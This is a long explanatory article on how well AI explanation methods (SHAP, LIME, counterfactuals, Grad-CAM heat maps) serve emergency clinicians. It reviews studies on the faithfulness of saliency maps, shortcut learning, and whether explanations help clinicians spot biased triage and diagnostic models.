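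*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanation methods concentrate too much on outputs, and that tools should also explain the data, how developers built the model and its measured quality. For a triage score, that could mean showing how old each input value is and how often similar predictions had been right. Most faults that a SHAP list misses would be easier to find with this information than with a better list.

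### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME, an older method than SHAP, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that approximates the complex one for similar cases. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's data, for example with a slightly higher heart rate or a lower lactate, and gets the complex model's prediction for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the input variables to those predictions, giving more influence to copies that closely resemble the real patient. The explanation consists of the weights assigned to the variables in that sum.

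To a clinician, a LIME explanation looks much like a SHAP list and allows the same quick check for an implausible value. But its contributions need not add up to the prediction, and because LIME generates altered copies of the patient's data at random, a second run can give different numbers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numerical inputs into bands and compared explanations for 120 cases. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between repeat runs, so a user comparing two single runs couldn't tell a real difference from random variation.

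A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) gives an example from heart disease: "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%." The ten clinicians in that study rated such statements higher than LIME's output.

This format suits a clinician who already doubts a particular value. If the woman's heart rate of 180 looks wrong, a useful counterfactual would be "with a heart rate of 80, the predicted risk would be about 20%". The nurse then knows that the priority may depend on the doubtful number and that the pulse is worth taking again. If the priority would stay the same, the nurse can move on.

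Many different changes could produce the same result. The software might return a lower lactate, a lower heart rate, or an age 20 years younger, which is no help at the bedside. It also won't prompt clinicians to examine the calf if no findings were recorded there.

### Models that need no separate explanation

An additive model calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up. Its developers can draw a curve for each input, such as age or oxygen, and together the curves fully describe the model. A point score is simpler and might give two points for low oxygen and one for age over 65, so a clinician can check the total by hand in under a minute. *SHAPoint* (2025) combines the two approaches by turning the Shapley values of a complex model into a short table of points.

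Models like these remove the problem of unfaithful explanations, and they aren't always less accurate. Cantaş Türkiş and Varol compared several models using data from 1,572 emergency patients with suspected sepsis. They measured the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, which is 0.5 for guessing. An additive model scored 0.766, and the best of the more complex models scored 0.767. The additive model also found the largest share of the sepsis cases, 84.5%. The models were tested on only about 470 patients from a single hospital, so a modest difference in accuracy is still possible.

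In Amiens, the neural network scored 0.832 on the same measure, while logistic regression, a simple additive model, scored 0.715. The models had similar accuracy and precision at a single threshold (Arnaud et al.), which makes it harder to judge how much the difference in scores matters in practice. A hospital should probably try a simple model first and require evidence before replacing it with a complex one.

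Additive models can miss the effect of factors in combination. In the worked example, an additive model that matched the first three risks could not reach the combined risk of 34%. Plain addition gives 24%, and adding log-odds, as logistic regression does, gives about 27%. Developers can include a term for the pair of factors, but every such term makes the model harder to read.

The label "interpretable" also deserves some scepticism. The Korean developers chose a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, over a more accurate model because they considered it easier for clinicians to understand. The forest matched the staff's triage level exactly for 61.0% of patients, compared with 67.4% for the alternative. But nobody can follow that many trees by eye, and the developers still needed separate methods to explain the model. They seem to have gained very little transparency in exchange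 for matching the staff's level for about six fewer patients per 100.

Even a truly readable model has most of the faults in the table. Its point total will be just as wrong if the calf finding is missing from the record or the lactate is old. However, a point score normally prints every item, including those that scored zero, so a nurse is more likely to notice "heart rate 80: 0 points" than to notice that heart rate is missing from a list of top factors.

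### When the explanation itself is unstable

With a complex model, the list depends on technical choices that the clinician never sees. The most troublesome choices involve correlated inputs, which rise and fall together. If systolic and diastolic blood pressure carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either and predict about equally well. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) trained a group of models on data from the Framingham heart study. SHAP ranked the two blood pressures as the most important inputs in one model and as the least important in some others.

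*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be at once complete, faithful to the model and stable when developers retrain it. In 68% of the paper's 77 public datasets, the most important feature changed. A hospital that retrains its triage model each year could find that the same patient gets a new "main reason" although the model's accuracy has not changed. Averaging over many models makes the rankings steadier, because similar inputs then get similar shares of the importance.

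Developers often create correlated inputs themselves. The Korean model uses heart rate, systolic pressure and the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic pressure. The researchers measured the importance of heart rate by shuffling its values and recording how much performance fell. But the shock index was still calculated from the real heart rate, so the method may have understated heart rate's importance.

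Correlation between inputs also matters when SHAP fills in missing values, which it can do in two ways. Both are valid, but they measure different things. The first draws each missing value separately, so it can combine one patient's systolic pressure of 85 with another's diastolic pressure of 95, which is physically impossible. The second draws only values that fit the patient's known ones, but it can credit an input the model ignores if that input is correlated with one the model uses.

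Attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) describes them as explaining how a patient's risk differs from that of a reference individual. If the woman's 34% risk is compared with the average visitor's 10%, the attributions must account for 24 percentage points. If it is compared with the average for patients already under observation for sepsis, which might be 30%, they must account for only 4. Some contributions could change sign, since a heart rate of 110 is high for the waiting room but perhaps low for the resuscitation bay. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that the "average" patient may not resemble any typical case, and that SHAP can be unstable for patients close to a decision threshold.

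Different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) found that, on emergency admission data, SHAP ranked the patient's main complaint much higher than LIME or a counterfactual method did. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (2023) compared SHAP with two other methods on hospital records and found poor to moderate agreement. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest correlation between the rankings from SHAP, LIME and the shuffling method was 0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

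*Using Explainable AI to Cross-Validate Socio-economic Disparities Among Covid-19 Patient Mortality* (2023) reports better agreement between SHAP and LIME, with correlations of 0.69 for factors that raised the predicted risk of death and 0.82 for factors that lowered it. The two methods can therefore agree reasonably well, depending on the data and the model.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that much of the reported disagreement between methods is not a contradiction, because they calculate different quantities. It recommends checking that the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and treat missing inputs the same way before concluding that they conflict. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a physician much, because no one will run those checks while the woman waits if two displays give different main reasons for her score.

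Using only one method would hide the disagreement without making the list of factors more reliable. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that make the same predictions can still produce different attributions. The leading factors seem more stable than the rest when the model stays the same. In the hospital-record comparison, all three methods ranked the same feature first for at least one outcome. In the 120-case study, grouping inputs into bands never changed SHAP's top three, although it reordered factors further down. Clinicians should therefore put little weight on whether a factor ranks fourth or seventh.

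### Reading an attribution as a cause

SHAP shows how the model used an input, which may be unrelated to what would happen if someone changed it. "Heart rate: +9 points" does not necessarily mean that the woman's heart rate is putting her in danger, though it is easy to read it that way. Her heart may be racing because she has a clot. A drug that slowed it would lower the model's prediction without treating the clot. Counterfactual explanations are even easier to misread this way because they are phrased like advice.

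*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes an "interpretability gap". SHAP and LIME mark a factor as important without showing why, so clinicians supply the reason from their own medical knowledge. They may then assume the model uses the factor as they would, and feel more reassured than they should.

Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a well-known example in which a model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. The pattern was real, but it existed because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. An accurate attribution would list asthma as a factor that lowers risk, and a clinician who took this literally might withhold the care that had kept the risk low.

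The Amiens results could mislead clinicians in a similar way. Arriving with chest pain or after fainting considerably lowered the predicted chance of admission, and for one patient whom the hospital sent home, breathlessness with fewer than 32 breaths a minute lowered it by 12 points. These symptoms don't make patients safer. The model predicts admission rather than danger, and many people with chest pain go home once an ECG and blood tests have ruled out a heart attack. A triage nurse who saw "chest pain" among the reasons for a low score could treat the patient as less urgent and delay those tests.

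## Do heat maps on scans and X-rays show what the model used?

A list of factors can explain a triage score, but a chest X-ray may have four million pixels, too many for a ranked list to be useful. Image models usually come with a saliency map, or heat map, instead. The way software makes these maps doesn't guarantee that a red patch over the lung shows where the model found pneumonia, though it is easy to read it that way.

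### From a score to a coloured overlay

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that is now one of the most widely used for making heat maps. It works on convolutional networks, image models that pass a picture through many layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid, called a feature map, that records how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image.

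Suppose the scan reader gives the breathless woman's X-ray a high score for pneumonia. Grad-CAM then works as follows:

1. The software takes the raw pneumonia score, before the model converts it to a probability.
2. For every cell of every feature map, it calculates the gradient, meaning how fast the score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients across each feature map. The average becomes the map's weight, which is negative if the pattern counts against pneumonia.
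4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results together, cell by cell.
5. It replaces negative totals with zero.
6. It stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it, usually with red for the highest values.

In symbols:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Here y is the score, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), Z is the number of cells, αₖ is the weight and L is the heat map.

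An invented example network has two feature maps of four cells each. One map responds to hazy patches and has a weight of 2. The other responds to crisp blood vessels, a sign of healthy lung, and has a weight of −1.

| Part of the image | Hazy patches | Crisp vessels | Weighted total | Heat map |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Upper right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
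| Lower right | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The lower right is red on the overlay. The upper left counted against pneumonia and the lower left had no effect, but the two look identical. The physician also can't tell from the red cell that the model was responding to haze. Because software usually scales the colours to each image, the highest cell may be red even when the score is low.

Real grids are only slightly finer than this. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) note in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that Grad-CAM's grid can be 14 by 14 cells, stretched over an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each cell then covers about 20,000 pixels, so the overlay's smooth contours come from the stretching.

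### Lesion outlines and similar past cases

A lesion outline can look much like a heat map, but it is a prediction of where the disease is, made by a model trained on images in which radiologists had drawn around the disease. A physician can check the outline against the image. If a separate model produced the pneumonia score, the outline doesn't show how that model calculated it. Grad-CAM usually explains models trained only with whole-image labels, which don't mark where a pneumonia begins and ends.

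Models trained to locate disease do so more accurately than saliency maps. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared eight saliency methods with such models. The score used rises when a map covers more of the diseased area and falls when it highlights anything else, and a perfect score is 1. For pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse, the saliency maps scored between 0.024 and 0.224, and the trained model scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the maps scored between 0.160 and 0.519, and the trained model scored 0.596.

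They also tried using the same shape for every patient, the average of all the radiologists' markings in the training and validation data. It scored 0.142 and 0.465 on the two diseases, and only one of the eight saliency methods clearly beat it on both. A hospital that wants to know where the disease is should therefore get a model trained to locate it. One such model, *CheXseg* (2021), learned from both expert outlines and saliency maps. It overlapped better with the reference outlines than radiologists did on three findings, but did worse on the others.

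An example-based explanation shows past cases instead of marking the image. Some software retrieves the X-rays that most resemble the new one. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested another approach, which ranks training images by how much the model's error on the new image would change if developers retrained the model without that training image. If the software returns five confirmed pneumonia cases for the woman's X-ray, her physician can compare them with hers and judge whether the resemblance is medically meaningful. But the physician still doesn't know which shared feature the model used, and all five X-rays might come from the same machine.

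Researchers can also ask a language model that reads images to locate a finding, as in *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025). The location is a second answer and may have little to do with how the model reached its first answer.

### Does the map depend on what the model learned?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps barely depend on the model they are supposed to explain. They took trained networks and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This erases what the network learned, so a faithful map should change drastically. Grad-CAM's maps did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the contours in any picture without any training.

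In a second check, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so the networks could only memorise random labels. Some methods still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image.

Arun and colleagues repeated the weight test on chest X-rays. Five of the eight methods failed it for pneumothorax and two failed it for pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation passed this time, but the threshold was different. A map only had to become as different from the original as the maps of two unrelated X-rays are from each other. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results also depend on the task, and Guided Backpropagation passed that paper's modified test too. A pass or a fail is therefore weaker evidence about a method in general than the 2018 results suggested.

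More worryingly, XRAI, the method that located disease best in the X-ray study, failed the weight test on both diseases. Its maps could mark the right spot while depending too little on what the model had learned, so a plausible map may not show what the model used.

Newer studies mostly report maps that pass the weight test. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested Grad-CAM on a convolutional network and on a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches. When they randomised only the final layer, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports large changes for a transformer that produces its own patch-level maps, and *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) builds a similar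 explanation into a chest X-ray model. Designs like these may well solve much of the faithfulness problem. However, passing the weight test only rules out maps that don't depend on the model, and a bad model can still have a faithful map.

### Does the map point to the disease?

A localisation test compares the heat map with a radiologist's outline of the finding. Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods this way on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew their own to provide a human benchmark. The researchers measured overlap (the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover) and hit rate (the share of findings for which the map's highest point fell inside the reference outline).

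Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 27% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% worse. It had better overlap than the radiologists for two findings, including consolidation, the dense shadowing typical of pneumonia. It did worst on lung lesions, where its hit rate was 66% lower than theirs. Small or irregular findings were generally harder to locate, which is a problem in emergency medicine because a small pneumothorax can matter a great deal. Maps tended to be better placed when the model was more confident.

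A model can also be accurate while its heat map highlights the wrong area. The model detected tubes, wires and other devices very accurately, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but the map's highest point fell on the device only 36% of the time.

Four years later, Chapagai and colleagues still found a gap. On 520 findings from the same collection of X-rays, the hit rate was 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The convolutional network's map located an enlarged heart 96% of the time at the hospital where the model was trained, but located thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time at two hospitals in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is big and always in roughly the same place, so a map needs little precision to hit it.

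There is much less evidence on head CT. *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification* (2025) compares heat maps from this family of methods with outlines of the bleeds. In its examples, the heat maps depended heavily on the layer from which the software took the feature maps. Earlier layers often highlighted broad regions, while deeper layers gave more tightly focused ones. A physician looking at the overlay wouldn't know which layer the developers had chosen.

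The closest figures come from MRI scans of brain tumours. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) reported an average overlap between heat maps and true tumour outlines of 0.157 for Grad-CAM and 0.259 for its refinement, Grad-CAM++. Both figures are inflated because the researchers used the true outline to choose the best cut-off for each image.

### What a well-placed or badly placed map implies

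A false alarm for pneumonia usually happens because something in the chest resembles pneumonia, such as overlapping shadows. A heat map that shows exactly what the model used will mark those shadows and look just like the map for a real pneumonia.

Chapagai and colleagues tested how often this happens, using 303,768 decisions per model from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Stanford and Hanoi. They divided the chest's share of the heat by its share of the image. If the chest fills 60% of the image and holds 96% of the heat, the result is 1.6. For the convolutional network, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and false alarms.

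The researchers then measured how often a correct alarm had a more chest-centred map than a false one, with 50% expected by chance. For the convolutional network, the figure was 48% at NIH, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. The model's confidence distinguished correct alarms from false ones better, at 61% to 69%. Adding the map to a detector based on confidence never improved it by more than about one percentage point. In Hanoi it made the detector worse, because the weak relationship between maps and errors at NIH was reversed there.

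This is strong evidence that a heat map that highlights the right organ should not be reassuring. It is weaker evidence against heat maps in general, because the measure counts any part of the chest as the right place. A radiologist might see red over normal lung and dismiss the alarm, but no radiologists took part in this comparison of correct and false alarms.

Missed disease is even harder to catch, because software that displays maps only for positive findings gives the physician no map to check. At Stanford, the convolutional network's detection of fluid in the lungs fell from 42% of cases to under 1%, largely because a cut-off chosen at NIH did not suit the new hospital. When the researchers made maps for negative results, missed findings tended to have more concentrated heat than true negatives. But the model's score already contained most of that information, and the maps helped only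 after the researchers recalibrated the detector with labelled local cases.

Saporta and colleagues point out that when a heat map is centred in the wrong place, the model may be relying on something irrelevant, the saliency method may be misrepresenting the model, or both. The map alone doesn't show which. They call a good model with a bad map the "nightmare scenario", because people would reject a model that works. Heat that seems misplaced may also be reasonable. For example, an enlarged heart may be part of the evidence for fluid in the lungs.

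The 2026 results suggest that physicians who treated a misplaced map as proof of error would reject many correct findings. Among the outlined findings at Stanford that the models correctly flagged, the map's highest point lay outside the radiologists' outline for 31% with the convolutional network and 85% with the transformer. These maps were often misplaced because Grad-CAM suits transformers poorly.

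### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Heat maps might be most useful for exposing shortcuts, such as a model's reliance on a hospital's printed tag. To test this in 2022, Adebayo and colleagues took X-rays of hands and knees, along with photographs of dogs, and added a tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one category. For instance, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag "MGH". They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that category more than 85% of the time.

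They tested four kinds of saliency map, but not Grad-CAM. When the tag was in the image, the maps highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. For the blurred background, the similarity was at most 0.21.

When the tag was absent, the maps gave no useful sign that the model depended on it. For three of the four methods, the maps differed from a normal model's, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, but the differences did not point to a tag, and a physician has no normal model for comparison. The maps also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it.

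In the second part of the study, 200 people with varying experience of machine learning rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who had no warning about shortcuts, the typical rating for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types tested, so explanations made people somewhat warier but not enough to reject the model. Among those who had a warning, only one group rejected it, with a typical rating of 2. That group saw scores for how much the model depended on named concepts, which software can calculate only for concepts that someone has already thought of.

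*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. That would help developers more than emergency physicians, who have a single X-ray and usually don't know which shortcuts to look for. If the woman's X-ray has no tag, there is nothing for the map to highlight. Some shortcuts also have no location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which a heat map could not highlight.

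Once someone suspects a shortcut, a developer can test for it more directly than with a heat map by adding the tag to a few hundred X-rays and counting how many predictions change. The researchers used this test to confirm that their own models were faulty.

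## Can explanations expose a biased model?

Explanations have exposed seriously flawed medical models, but mostly to developers and researchers who could study thousands of records. A physician looking at one patient would have difficulty detecting bias against a group, because that bias only becomes visible when patients are compared.

### What developers have found

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), describes the results. Neural networks were the most accurate models, scoring 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But a less accurate system, which learned readable rules, had produced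 the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, the example mentioned earlier. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and this aggressive treatment explained the pattern.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma input, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also get more aggressive treatment, which would make their risk look lower than it is. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but could be corrected by changing one weight.

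Caruana and colleagues then fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 of these pneumonia patients. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) or a random forest (0.846), and its curves showed the asthma pattern again. A developer could delete that curve or redraw it. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The breathless woman has chronic lung disease, so this model would have lowered her predicted risk.

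Nobody noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the rule-based system had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural network had probably learned something about both. Reading the simple model therefore did not show everything a complex model could learn from the same records.

Someone also has to notice that a pattern is odd, since nothing in the curves marks it as wrong. Asthma was an easy case because doctors know that it makes pneumonia more dangerous.

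Researchers have also used explanations to find shortcuts in image models. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported AI systems that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) applied explanation methods to such systems and found that the systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed at new hospitals. This was largely because of how developers had gathered the images. If the X-rays with COVID-19 come from one source and those without it from another, anything that identifies the source also predicts the diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists the patient's position and text on the image as typical shortcuts, and notes that the problem extends beyond COVID-19.

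DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a model on data from elsewhere isn't enough, because a shortcut may work at the new hospital too. An accuracy figure alone would not reveal such a shortcut, which is a good argument for developers to use explanations. But a heat map can't highlight some shortcuts, such as image sharpness or the scanner type in the hip fracture model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models built to check whether one property, such as sharpness, differs between X-rays with and without COVID-19. They found differences in sharpness and contrast in one open dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

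Even when an explanation is faithful and exposes a bad input, a physician and a developer may interpret it differently. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an intensive care model in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor of death. A physician who saw "visit from priest" in one patient's explanation might well agree with the prediction, since priests often come when staff expect a death. A developer would notice that the model relied partly on the staff's own judgement and could go wrong if the hospital changed its visiting arrangements.

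### Why one patient's explanation rarely shows bias

Suppose a triage model misses 5% of critically ill patients who speak English and 15% of those who need an interpreter, because notes taken through an interpreter are shorter and leave out symptoms. For each missed patient, whichever language they speak, the explanation lists normal blood pressure, normal oxygen and mild pain. It can't list symptoms that were never recorded.

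An audit of 1,000 critically ill patients from each group would find about 50 misses in one group and 150 in the other. A physician who treats 20 critically ill patients a year through an interpreter would see about three misses, instead of the one expected at a 5% miss rate. But a model with a 5% miss rate for everyone would still miss three or more of those 20 patients in about one year out of 13, so even a physician who kept count could reasonably put the difference down to bad luck.

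Auditors can use explanations alongside these counts. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests checking whether inputs such as race, gender or age have disproportionate importance across all patients, and comparing the main factors in correct and incorrect predictions. It warns that the two sets of factors may overlap, so it also recommends fairness measures, such as comparing error rates across groups. These measures are needed because a model can give race no importance and still treat racial groups differently.

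A model can be racially biased through a proxy, an input that stands in for another. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) found that White patients at a Boston hospital were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to arrive by ambulance. A model that treats ambulance arrival as a sign of severity will therefore tend to favour White patients. For instance, if ambulance arrival adds 6 percentage points to the predicted risk, and half of White patients but 35% of equally ill Black patients come by ambulance, White patients get an average advantage of 0.9 points (6 × 0.15). The explanation of one patient's prediction doesn't show this advantage. It lists "Arrived by ambulance: +6 points", which looks reasonable because patients who come by ambulance are often sicker.

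Biased labels are even harder to see, because the explanation may contain no suspicious input. The best-known case is a widely used programme for selecting patients who needed extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the programme used healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients, so the programme gave them lower risk scores than equally ill White patients. An explanation might have listed "few hospital stays" and "few prescriptions" as reasons for a low score. Those would be sensible reasons to expect low costs, and the explanation would be faithful, but the model was predicting costs when it should have been predicting illness.

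Triage models that learn from staff decisions, like the Korean one, can have the same problem. Zhang cites the Californian study of 5.3 million visits, which found that Black male patients had a 41% higher chance of undertriage than White female patients. A model imitating those decisions would repeat the disparity. In *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reproduce emergency triage decisions so that they could measure gender bias in the people who made them.

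### A trial of explanations for a biased AI

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test with clinicians, a randomised trial of 457 hospitalist physicians (doctors who care for patients on the wards), nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

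Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Depending on the version, the biased model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over, heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, or COPD as likely when the X-ray was blurred. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

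Accuracy, as The Hospitalist explains, was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard AI, no explanation | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased AI, no explanation | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 |

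The biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard AI raised it. Explanations recovered only about 2.3 percentage points of the loss, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

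One objection is that the explanations were poor. Heat maps are an awkward way to show that a model relies on age or weight, and they can't mark a blur that covers the whole X-ray. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that much work remains to develop better explanation tools. A list that gave "age 84" as the main reason for predicting pneumonia would have stated the input plainly, but it might not have helped much. Old age does make pneumonia more likely, and obesity does raise the risk of heart failure, so both reasons would seem plausible. The fault was in how heavily the model relied on them, which, as noted earlier, few people could judge from a list.

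The clinicians may also have had too little experience with AI. The trial ran from April 2022 to January 2023, when few hospital clinicians would have had much practice reading heat maps. Training could improve the result, but a general warning may not be enough. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, most groups warned about shortcuts still didn't reject the faulty model.

The trial's design also limits its conclusions. Three biased predictions are hardly enough to notice a pattern, and a clinician who used the tool for months would have more chances. The participants couldn't examine a patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and they may have been less careful than at work because their mistakes hurt nobody. However, they also worked without interruptions. It is hard to say in which direction these differences would move the result.

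No emergency physicians took part in the trial, but the task is close to theirs. The physician treating the breathless woman has to consider the same three diagnoses, often with less information than the trial provided. The result is a strong reason not to rely on heat maps to protect emergency patients from a biased model, but it is much weaker evidence about explanations that list the inputs in words.

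### Recommending an action or flagging a risk

Changing how the software phrases biased advice may do more to offset the bias than adding explanations. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of phrasing with 438 clinicians from US and Canadian hospitals and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each person read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

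The researchers randomly varied whether each man was White or Black, and whether the summary identified him as Muslim. They also built a biased AI by training GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short examples until it suggested calling the police much more often for Black or Muslim men. Some participants received its output as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag warning of a risk of violence, or no flag if the AI suggested medical help. Other groups received advice from an unbiased AI or no advice.

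Without AI, clinicians were no more likely to call the police for Black or Muslim men than for other men. When the biased AI gave recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for White men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. If clinicians had called the police for 30 in 100 White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean about 40 in 100 Black men. When the biased AI gave flags instead, the odds ratios were 1.12 for Black men and 0.79 for Muslim men, and neither differed significantly from 1.

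The difference between recommendations and flags is less certain for Black men, because the groups had only 79 to 102 clinicians each and the plausible ranges with recommendations (1.06 to 2.25) and with flags (0.76 to 1.65) overlap a good deal. The difference is clearer in how often clinicians followed the AI. A recommendation from the biased AI to call the police multiplied their odds of doing so by 2.82, while a flag had no detectable effect.

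Good advice also had less influence on clinicians when it came as a flag. When the AI was unbiased, a recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. This is the same trade-off as in the earlier example of 100 patients. Still, clinicians responded to flags from the unbiased AI but not to those from the biased one. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased AI may have flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable.

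The study did not test explanations, and emergency department staff don't typically choose between an ambulance and the police. But the same choice of phrasing arises in their work. Software could display an instruction to assign the breathless woman to level IV, or it could display her estimated risk and leave the level to the triage nurse. The experiment gives some reason to prefer showing the risk estimate if the hospital isn't sure the model is fair.

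### Changing one detail and running the model again

A more direct way to look for bias is counterfactual testing. The tester changes one detail in a patient's record, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. For a triage model, Aljohani and colleagues define the result as:

Δ = (level with the detail) − (level without it)

Level I is the most urgent, so a positive Δ means the detail made the model rate the patient as less urgent. If the model puts the breathless woman at level II without "six visits this year" and at level III with it, Δ is +1. The tester repeats this for hundreds of patients and counts how often the level changes, and in which direction.

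In this method, the tester chooses the change in advance, whereas in the counterfactual explanations described earlier, software finds it. The method also doesn't need an explanation from the model, so its results don't depend on whether an explanation is faithful, and it works on models whose inner workings are secret.

Testing a model for bias needs careful controls. Aljohani and colleagues tested ten openly available language models on records of 352 visits to a children's emergency department. One model gave the same answer in five identical runs for fewer than 4% of patients, and they excluded it because its random changes would have looked like bias.

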